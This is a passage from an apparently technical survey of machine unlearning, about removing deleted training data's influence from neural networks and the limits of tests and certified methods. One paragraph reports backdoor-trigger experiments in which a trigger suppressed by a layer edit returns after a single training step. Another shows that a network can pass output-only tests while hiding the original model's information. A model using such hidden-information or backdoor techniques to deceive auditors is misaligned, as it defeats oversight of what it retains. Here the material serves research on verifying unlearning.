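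Dolgova and colleagues do not analyse a plain warm start in this example, but their equations can be adapted to it. The network learns the product at a speed proportional to $1/(1+e^q)$, where $q$ measures its confidence in the correct label. If the original model gives every retained sample a 99.9% probability of its correct class, then by the time the warm start has learned as much about the product as a cold start with confidence $q$, it is learning more slowly by a factor of

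$$\frac{1+999\,e^{q}}{1+e^{q}}\ \ge\ 500.$$

The warm start would eventually learn the product, but it would take at least 500 times as long.

One experiment tested whether missing features matter in practice by training a new last layer on the ViT-Tiny networks to recognise 102 kinds of flower, with all the other layers frozen. The original network and the cold starts had all begun from weights pretrained on a large set of other photographs.

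| Network | Missing features on flower images | Accuracy on flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 0 | 90.29% |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71% |
| Warm start | 0.139 | 79.62% |

The warm-started network had changed a good deal and passed the accuracy test on the deleted classes, but by this measure it was further from the cold-started network than the original network was.

The lost accuracy is not itself a trace of the deleted data. The five epochs of warm-started training may have damaged the pretrained features, since they also left accuracy on the retained data at 94.1%, compared with 100% for the cold start. Bae and colleagues' control, which continues the original training without a deletion, would help separate this damage from any trace of the deleted data. A good score on the flower test would not prove unlearning either, since the original network does almost as well as the cold start.

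They also test more directly for traces of the deleted classes by training a new last layer on the retained data and half of the deleted images, then measuring accuracy on all the deleted images. Apart from the original network and a method that barely changed it, networks whose features on the deleted images differed more from the cold start's also had accuracies further from the cold start's, some higher and some lower.

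### Why passing the tests is not proof

Exact unlearning requires the whole distribution over parameters to match the one produced by retraining from a cold start. A finite set of tests can show a mismatch but cannot rule one out.

For tests that use only outputs, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove something stronger. Take any network $g$ that passes, with last-hidden-layer activations $h_g$, output weights $V$ and output bias $b$. Add the original network's last-hidden-layer activations $h_f$ alongside them, and connect these to the output with weights of zero:

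$$\tilde g(x)=V^{\top}h_g(x)+0^{\top}h_f(x)+b=g(x).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so they get the same scores on accuracy, membership inference, residual knowledge and output distance to retrained networks. But anyone who can read the hidden layer of $\tilde g$ can recover everything the original network's last hidden layer contained. Putting the departed client's 2-hour adjustment back into the cleaning model was a small version of this construction.

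No warm start would produce such a network by itself, but ordinary edits can hide information in a similar way. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks on images, some of which had a hidden trigger and a false label, so that the networks learned to give that label in response to the trigger. Editing a single layer, either the last or a middle one, reduced the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, depending on the type of trigger. After an edit to the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean images and 8 with the trigger raised the success rate to between 76% and 100%. The same step left the rate at 1 to 2% in a network that had never seen the trigger. After an edit to a middle layer, it took five steps for the trigger to work again.

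Tests are stronger when they also examine the network's hidden layers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues train simple linear classifiers, called *probes*, on each hidden layer and compare their scores with those from several cold starts. When they deleted the digit 3 from the training data of a small image network, almost every method they tried reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less. But none of the approximate methods matched the cold starts on every probe. Even a perfect match would show only that the chosen probes found no difference, and Thudi and colleagues' argument that no one can prove a deletion from the parameters alone would still apply.

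Outputs alone can be enough for the test when the tester knows the model's exact form. If a ridge regression uses $d$ known features, its outputs on $d$ linearly independent inputs determine all its weights. The tester can then compare those weights with the solution on the retained data.

Otherwise the proof has to come from the procedure, as it does when a warm start converges to a unique minimiser. Bhattacharjee and colleagues extend this kind of proof to a process that also calculates image features. They calculate the features using filters designed without looking at any data, then fit a ridge regression to them, which they can solve again exactly after each deletion.

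The process also chooses the penalty and lets the model label extra images for its own training, and a deletion could change either choice. If the weights change by $\Delta$, the difference between two class scores for an image with features $\phi$ changes by at most

$$\sqrt2\,\|\phi\|\,\|\Delta\|.$$

A label whose lead is larger than this cannot change, so the procedure rechecks only the others. It handles the choice of penalty either in the same way or by recalculating each candidate's score. The procedure provably gives the same model as a complete rerun, and the two matched, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets.

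The proof requires giving up some accuracy. With hand-designed filters, the model classifies only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Features from a large pretrained network raise this to 98%, but then the proof does not cover the images used to train that network.

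## Changing the procedure so that the deleted data's influence is removed

When warm-started retraining stalls at the original model, a developer can change the model so that only one solution exists, choose a different solution that fits the retained data, restart from an altered or earlier version of the network, add noise, or train the network to fit the deleted data less well. Few of these methods give exact unlearning for a network, and those that do must be set up before the deletion request arrives.

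### Training only a convex layer on fixed features

Ridge regression has a unique minimiser whatever the features are, including features that a neural network computes. Suppose a network's hidden layers turn an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$, and the developer freezes them and trains only a linear last layer $W$ on the deletable data:

$$\min_W\ \tfrac12\sum_i\|W\phi(x_i)-y_i\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2.$$

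A warm start on this objective gives exact unlearning after a deletion, as in any ridge regression. A ResNet-18 has 512 features before its last layer, so the developer can also solve the equations directly with a 512-by-512 matrix.

The idea of splitting a network this way comes from Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*. They divide the training data into *core data*, which nobody will ask to delete, and *user data*, which people may withdraw. Ordinary training on the core data produces the weights $w_c$. The user data then train a second set of weights, $w_u$, through a linear approximation of the whole network:

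$$f(x)=f_{w_c}(x)+\nabla_w f_{w_c}(x)\cdot w_u.$$

With a squared loss and a squared penalty on $w_u$, the objective is strongly convex, so exactly one value of $w_u$ minimises it for any set of retained data. If every user withdraws, the developer sets $w_u$ to zero.

Golatkar and colleagues report that their model is much more accurate than the plain last-layer classifier they use as a baseline, and close in accuracy to an ordinary network fine-tuned on the same data. To achieve this with a ResNet-50, they had to replace its ReLU units with leaky ones, which still respond slightly to negative inputs. Their model has as many user weights as the network has parameters, which makes the matrix of second derivatives too large to compute or store. The developer can therefore only approach the exact solution step by step.

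Both versions are exact only if the deleted data had no part in training the fixed weights. Freezing the hidden layer of a network already trained on that data does not meet this condition. In the two-unit network, $f(x)=\operatorname{relu}(x)+4\operatorname{relu}(x-1.5)$, refitting the output weights with a ridge penalty would bring unit B's output weight to zero, but the unit's threshold of 1.5, which came from training on the deleted sample, would stay in the parameter file.

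### Weight decay on the whole network

A simpler change is to add weight decay to the whole network. At an interpolating solution, the gradient of the objective is then $\lambda\theta$ instead of zero, so retraining from a warm start changes the weights. Weights that do not affect the network's outputs on the retained data shrink towards zero at the same slow rate as in a linear model, so unit B in the two-unit network eventually disappears.

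Weight decay does not guarantee unlearning, because a network's objective can still have several stationary points. The earlier classifier $N(x)=\operatorname{relu}(w_1x)+\operatorname{relu}(w_2x)$ had weights of 7 and $-7$ after training on $x=1$ and $x=-1$. If the developer deletes $x=-1$ and continues training with the logistic loss and $\lambda=0.01$, the warm start ends at about $(3.36,\,0)$. The second weight has shrunk from $-7$ to about 0, so the network no longer makes a confident prediction for the deleted sample.

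But a cold start with both weights positive ends at about $(1.96,\,1.96)$, where the objective is lower. The warm start cannot reach this point because its second weight approaches zero from below and never becomes positive, so warm-starting is still not exact unlearning.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that fine-tuning with weight decay may cause some forgetting but carries no formal guarantee. In Block and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, where a cold start scores 100%, the median score after ten epochs was 73% without weight decay and 92% with it when the methods had access to 10% of the retained data. With access to only 1%, the medians were 76% without weight decay and 75% with it. Each median comes from only five trials.

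### Moving to the smallest network that fits

Weight decay shrinks every weight, including those needed to fit the retained data. Block and colleagues' method, MinNorm-OG (OG stands for "orthogonal gradient"), shrinks the weights only in directions that do not affect the network's predictions on the retained data.

Let $g_i=\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_i)$ be the output gradient for retained sample $i$. A small change $\Delta$ in the parameters changes the prediction for that sample by about $g_i^{\top}\Delta$. The method therefore solves

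$$\min_\Delta\ \|\theta+\Delta\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^{\top}\Delta=0\ \text{ for each } i.$$

If $P$ projects onto the span of the output gradients, the solution is

$$\Delta=-\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,(I-P)\,\theta.$$

The part of $\theta$ inside the span stays the same, and the rest is multiplied by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The method adds $\Delta$ to the parameters, takes a gradient step on the retained loss to repair any damage to the fit, and repeats.

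For a linear model, the output gradients are the retained inputs, which never change, so the constraint is exact. With $\lambda=0$, one step gives $P\theta$, which Block and colleagues prove is the minimum-norm solution on the retained data. In the two-job oven example, this step takes the original model $(1,2)$ to $(1,0)$. With the small ridge penalty, reaching almost the same model took more than 5,000 steps.

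The minimum-norm solution $P\theta$ matches the result of a cold start from zero. If the developer's cold starts begin from random weights $w_0$, their results keep the component $(I-P)w_0$, which $P\theta$ lacks. Drawing a fresh $w_0$ and adding $(I-P)w_0$ to $P\theta$ gives the same distribution as those cold starts.

The two-unit network is a favourable case. Its output gradients are zero for all of unit B's parameters, so one step with $\lambda=0$ deletes B. Unit A's weights, both equal to 1, point along its output gradient at $x=1$ and do not change if A has no bias. The network then computes $\operatorname{relu}(x)$, so its output at the deleted $x=2$ falls from 4 to 2.

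In general, the constraint preserves the output only for small changes in the weights. Moving unit A's weights from $(1,1)$ to $(1.1,\,0.9)$ satisfies the constraint, but the output at $x=1$ falls to 0.99. The method therefore needs the penalty on $\Delta$ and the repair steps.

Block and colleagues prove a weaker result for two-layer networks. Their theorem replaces the norm with the number of active hidden units and keeps the first layer fixed. The hidden activations on the $n_r$ retained samples span a space of dimension $s\le n_r$. Fitting the retained labels then amounts to solving $s$ independent linear equations for the output weights, and such a system always has a solution with at most $s$ nonzero weights. They prove that the method finds a network with at most $s$ active hidden units that fits the retained data. The developer can then also set the incoming weights of the unused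 units to zero without changing any prediction.

Block and colleagues write that the resulting network reveals no trace of the deleted data. This claim seems too strong, because the surviving units keep the incoming weights learned from all the data. The theorem also does not cover MinNorm-OG itself, which minimises the norm and changes every layer.

The experimental results are better than this theory would suggest. On the sine curve, MinNorm-OG had about half the error of plain descent after 1,000 epochs. On the coloured digits, it reached a median score of 100% after five epochs, even with 1% of the retained data. Descent on the retained loss combined with ascent on the deleted loss also reached 100%, but took eight epochs.

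In another test, Block and colleagues trained networks to recognise both the content and the colour of images, then deleted every image that was not grey. A network trained only on the grey images always predicts grey. MinNorm-OG gave the best trade-off between predicting grey and recognising the content, although every method lost accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Finding the projection adds on the order of $dn^2$ operations for $d$ parameters and $n$ output gradients. For a batch of 1,024 samples, this is small compared with an ordinary gradient step as long as the constraint uses fewer than 32 of those samples.

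### Giving the deleted samples new labels

Retraining from a warm start does not change the weights along the unconstrained directions, because no retained sample produces a gradient along them. The deleted samples do produce such gradients, so a developer can remove their influence by keeping them in the training set a little longer with different labels. *MUSO* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for an over-parameterised linear model, the right labels make the unlearning exact.

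Let $w_{\text{init}}$ be the weights from which the original training started, $w_o$ the original model, and $P_r$ the projection onto the span of the retained inputs. The new label for a deleted input $x_f$ is

$$\tilde y_f=x_f^{\top}\left[w_{\text{init}}+P_r\,(w_o-w_{\text{init}})\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the model that a cold start from $w_{\text{init}}$ would reach on the retained data. The new label is therefore the cold-started model's prediction for the deleted sample. The cold-started model fits all the new labels and differs from $w_o$ only within the span of the training inputs. Gradient descent from $w_o$ can reach only one such solution, so it ends at the cold-started model.

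In the oven example, the model cold-started from zero predicts 1 hour for the deleted job. Relabelling that job from 3 hours to 1 and training on both jobs moves the warm-started model from $(1,2)$ to $(1,0)$.

The formula already contains the retrained weights, so a developer with a linear model could use them directly instead of training. The result is more useful for explaining why arbitrary labels fail. Yang and colleagues deleted one digit from MNIST and compared linear models on fixed random features.

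| Model | Accuracy on the deleted digit | Squared distance from the retrained weights, per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 5.33% | 0 |
| Original | 100.00% | 0.1027 |
| Random new labels | 6.53% | 0.1037 |
| MUSO | 5.39% | 0.0001 |

Random labels brought the accuracy close to the retrained model's, but left the weights slightly further from it than the original weights were.

For networks, MUSO treats the last hidden layer's activations as the fixed features and recalculates the labels as those activations change. This is an approximation, and it starts from hidden layers trained partly on the deleted data. The developer also has to keep the original initial weights, the retained data and the deleted data until the procedure ends.

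In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) analyse over-parameterised logistic regression in which each deleted sample gets a fresh random label at every step while the retained samples keep their true labels. The random labels drive the *logit*, the score before conversion to a probability, to zero on the deleted samples. As the weight decay becomes very small, the model agrees with the retrained model on every retained sample, but it can still disagree on new inputs that resemble the deleted ones.

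Suppose the retained input is $(1,0)$ with a logit of 2, and the deleted input is $(1,1)$. The retrained model has weights $(2,0)$ and also gives the deleted input a logit of 2. Training on random labels for the deleted input pushes its logit to 0 while the retained input's logit stays at 2, so the weights become $(2,-2)$. For a new input halfway between the two, $(1,\,0.5)$, the retrained model gives a probability of 88% and the relabelled model gives 73%. More training on the retained sample cannot correct this difference.

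Checking the model on the retained data would therefore miss the error. Dolgova and Stich also observed the pattern in a network trained on MNIST. When they deleted the nines and trained only on those nines with random labels, accuracy fell most on the remaining digits that most resembled nines.

One proposed method trains a small network, the teacher, on the retained samples most similar to the deleted ones and uses its predictions as the new labels. These predictions in effect estimate, with less computation, the labels that MUSO calculates exactly for linear models. On CIFAR-100, with part of a class deleted, this method brought the network considerably closer to a retrained one than random labels did, but it has no guarantee for neural networks.

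### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

If a developer saved the network before training first used the deleted data, that *checkpoint* contains none of that data's influence. Continuing from it on the retained data is the same as resuming a cold start, so it gives exact unlearning for any kind of network. The developer also needs the optimiser's state from the same moment, and has to repeat all the training that came afterwards.

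The saving depends on when the deleted data first entered training. If a company trains in ten equal stages and the sample appears only in the eighth, returning to the end of the seventh saves 70% of the work. If every epoch goes through all the data, the sample appears in the first epoch, and returning to a point before it saves almost no work.

A later checkpoint has already learned from the deleted data. Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, give a certified method for this case. The original training takes $T$ steps of gradient descent on all the data. After a deletion, the developer returns to the checkpoint from $K$ steps before the end, takes $K$ steps on the retained data, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

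$$\sigma=\frac{2mG\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\,\varepsilon}\;h(K),$$

where $m$ of the $n$ samples are deleted, $G$ bounds the gradient of each sample's loss and $L$ bounds its curvature. The loss does not have to be convex. When $m$ is much smaller than $n$ and the step size is $\eta$,

$$h(K)\approx(1+\eta L)^T-(1+\eta L)^K.$$

At $K=T$ the noise is zero, and the method becomes an ordinary cold start. Below that, the noise falls very slowly as $K$ increases. With $T=1{,}000$ and $\eta L=0.01$, repeating 500 of the 1,000 steps reduces it by less than 1%, and repeating 990 still leaves nearly a tenth of it. The formula has to cover the worst case, in which the distance between two training runs grows by a factor of $1+\eta L$ at every step. In a strongly convex problem the runs would move closer together, which is why *Descent-to-Delete* needs so little noise.

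Mu and Klabjan tested the method on a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs of 100 celebrities by gender, and deleted all the photographs of a few of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, a membership attack scored 0.60 against a warm start, 0.52 against the method when it repeated about 37% of the training, and 0.50 against a cold start. For this comparison they fixed the noise at 0.01 instead of deriving it from a chosen $\varepsilon$, so the scores are not evidence that a strong certificate is practical. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the noise from the effect of the earlier checkpoint.

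A developer who saved no checkpoint can in principle run gradient descent backwards. Each earlier set of weights $\theta_t$ satisfies $\theta_t=\theta_{t+1}+\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $L(\theta)$ is the training loss and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\eta$ is small enough, this equation has one solution for $\theta_t$. Solving it requires all the original data, including the deleted data.

### Shrinking and perturbing the weights

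Another way to change the starting weights is to use Ash and Adams' method for models that gain data, which multiplies every weight by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and adds random noise before retraining. The altered network no longer fits the retained data, so its gradients are larger and retraining has to change the weights more.

Shrinking reduces the deleted data's influence without removing it. With $\alpha=0.4$ and no noise, the oven model $(1,2)$ becomes $(0.4,\,0.8)$. Retraining restores the first weight to 1 and leaves the second at 0.8, so 40% of the trace remains. Added noise hides this only if it is large compared with 0.8. Shrinking can remove more of the influence in a network, because several weights are multiplied together. In the two-unit network, unit B's contribution at $x=2$ falls to $0.4^2=16\%$ of its old value. The method is exact at $\alpha=0$ if the noise has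 the distribution of fresh initial weights, but it is then a cold start.

### Certified noise for any network

Koloskova and colleagues' method adds noise at each step instead of once. It first shortens the original parameter vector to a length of at most $C_0$ if necessary, and then repeats the update

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\operatorname{clip}(g)+\lambda\theta\right)+\xi,$$

where $g$ is the gradient on a batch of retained data, $\operatorname{clip}$ limits its length to $C_1$, and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction.

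To see why this works, imagine running the same procedure from a retrained model. The two runs start at most $2C_0$ apart. Because of the clipping, the gradients can separate them by at most another $2\eta C_1$ per step, however irregular the loss is, and each round of noise makes them harder to tell apart. Without weight decay, the best number of steps is $C_0/(\eta C_1)$, and the certificate then requires

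$$\sigma^2=\frac{36\,\eta\,C_0C_1\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

After these noisy steps, the developer continues ordinary training on the retained data. This cannot weaken the guarantee because it does not use the deleted data. The guarantee holds without convexity, smoothness or a unique minimiser. It is defined relative to a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps.

Koloskova and colleagues removed the influence of a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with about 20,000 parameters, at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The table shows how many epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

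| Accuracy | Cold start | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 |

They also trained a three-layer classifier on features from a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained on public images. On CIFAR-100, noisy fine-tuning took 32 epochs to reach 60% accuracy, and a cold start took 34. A single ridge layer on the same features would give exact unlearning without noise, so the certificate is useful here only if the extra layers make the classifier much more accurate.

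The noise destroys most of what the original network learned. In one CIFAR-10 run, Koloskova and colleagues used $\eta=0.01$, $\lambda=50$, $C_0=20$ and $\sigma=0.25$ for 30 steps. Each step halves every weight, so less than a billionth of the original weights survives directly. The noise vector added at each step has a length of about 35, which is longer than the clipped weight vector. Accuracy collapsed during these steps, then overtook the cold start's accuracy after about one epoch of ordinary training. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the network still held useful information. Because so little of the original weights remained, the advantage over the cold start may have more to do with the scale of the new starting weights.

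Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, turn this suspicion into a general argument. The certificate holds for any two starting points of limited length, so it also holds for the original model and a random initialisation. If $p$ is the probability that the procedure produces a poor model from the original weights, the probability from random weights is at most

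$$e^{\varepsilon}p+2\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $p=1\%$, that is about 2.7%. A procedure that reliably produces a good model from the original weights in a fixed number of steps would therefore also do so from random weights. Running it from random weights would be a way to retrain from scratch, so it cannot be faster than the fastest such method.

The argument applies only when the number of steps is fixed in advance and the certificate covers every starting point. It also assumes that retraining to a slightly weaker performance guarantee takes about as long as retraining to the original one. It does not contradict the savings in the table, because ordinary training may not be the fastest way to retrain. Running the noisy procedure from random weights as a control would show how much of the saving comes from starting with the original model.

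Dolgova and Stich's method replaces the worst-case distance with a smaller, measured one. They train ten pairs of networks, where both networks in a pair use the same random seed but only one sees data like the deleted data, and measure how far apart each pair ends up. They also add noise to one block of parameters at a time, so that each step damages the network less.

With ordinary noisy fine-tuning, a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover within 300 further steps. Deleting one class with the new method left accuracy on new images at 83.4%, against 86.1% for a cold start, and took 0.85 minutes instead of 46. The certificate now depends on the measured distance, so the stated $\varepsilon$ is too low if a deletion moves the network further than estimated from the ten pairs.

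### Pushing against the deleted data

With squared error, gradient ascent on the deleted samples' loss does nothing at an exactly interpolating solution, because the gradient there is zero. With logistic loss the gradient is never zero, and Melamed and colleagues prove that a single ascent step of the right size can work.

After long training, the parameters of the two-layer networks they study are close to a sum of output gradients with weights $\lambda_i y_i$. An ascent step of size $\beta$ on the deleted sample $l$ subtracts

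$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{q}}\;y_l\,\nabla_\theta N(\theta,x_l),$$

where $q=y_lN(\theta,x_l)$ measures the network's confidence in the sample's label. With $\beta=\lambda_l(1+e^{q})$, the step removes exactly the deleted sample's term. For a sample with $q=10$, this is about 22,000 times $\lambda_l$, so an ordinary learning rate would have almost no effect. A step that is much too large or too small leaves the network further from a stationary point for the retained data.

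Removing one term can disturb the rest. It changes the outputs for other samples in proportion to their inner product with the deleted input, and it may switch hidden units on or off. The theorem therefore requires inputs so close to perpendicular that ordinary images do not qualify. Under that assumption, the cosine between the new network and some approximately stationary point for the retained data is at least

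$$1-\frac{82\,\epsilon_d}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of samples and $\epsilon_d\le0.01$ limits how far the inputs are from perpendicular. For exactly perpendicular inputs, an unchanged network already has a cosine of about $1-1/(2m)$, so the bound is clearly better than doing nothing only when $\epsilon_d$ is below about 0.006.

A model can pass this test without being exactly unlearned. In the two-unit classifier, the right ascent step on $x=-1$ gives $(7,0)$, which leads to the same one-unit solution as weight decay, but a cold start might have found the shared solution. The guarantee is stronger for linear classifiers because the maximum-margin direction is unique and the step comes close to it.

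Repeated ascent has no natural stopping point, and in the sine-curve experiment it eventually ruined the network. Yu and colleagues identify a further problem for any method that uses gradients from the deleted data alone. They consider an over-parameterised linear model trained on two datasets in succession, once in each order. The same ascent procedure then runs on both resulting models. If $X_f$ holds the $k$ deleted inputs, each step multiplies the difference between the two models by

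$$I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X_f^{\top}X_f.$$

The difference between the two models grows exponentially within the span of the deleted inputs. With one deleted input of length 1 and $\eta=0.05$, a difference of 0.01 along that input becomes about 1.2 after 50 steps. The two models cannot both stay close to the same retrained model, and the procedure has no information about which order was used.

Yu and colleagues found the same dependence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets in turn, varying only the position of the dataset to be deleted, and then ran one epoch of unlearning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the deleted responses by 14.9 when that dataset had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. The accuracy that models lost on school mathematics problems after unlearning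 differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

The paper states that its theorem does not cover methods that use retained data, change the original training or rely on certified procedures. It therefore does not apply to warm starts, MinNorm-OG, MUSO or checkpoints. These methods can still depend on the training order, but the theorem does not show that they must fail.

### The remedies compared

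Two of the methods here give exact unlearning of a network without a full cold start. A developer can train a convex layer on features learned without any deletable data, or restart from a checkpoint saved before the deleted data entered training. The other methods offer a weaker certificate, a guarantee that holds only for simpler models, or no guarantee.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Data needed after the request | Cost |
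|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge layer on fixed features | Exact if the features never saw the deleted data | Retained data | One small regression; possibly lower accuracy |
| Weight decay on the whole network | None | Retained data | Slow when the penalty is small |
| MinNorm-OG | Exact for linear models, compared with a cold start from zero; not proved for ordinary networks | Some retained data | A projection for each batch, plus repair steps |
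| MUSO | Exact for over-parameterised linear models; approximate for networks | Retained and deleted data, original initial weights | Repeated relabelling and fine-tuning |
| Random labels plus retained data | None; errors remain near the deleted samples | Retained and deleted data | Short fine-tuning |
| Checkpoint from before the deleted data | Exact | Retained data, saved optimiser state | All training after the checkpoint |
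| Later checkpoint plus noise | Certified | Retained data | Heavy noise unless nearly all training is repeated |
| Shrink and perturb | None, unless it becomes a cold start | Retained data | Between a warm and a cold start |
| Noisy fine-tuning | Certified | Retained data | Large temporary loss of accuracy; modest saving in time |
| One gradient-ascent step | Close to a stationary point, if inputs are nearly perpendicular | Deleted data | One step, but its size must be right |
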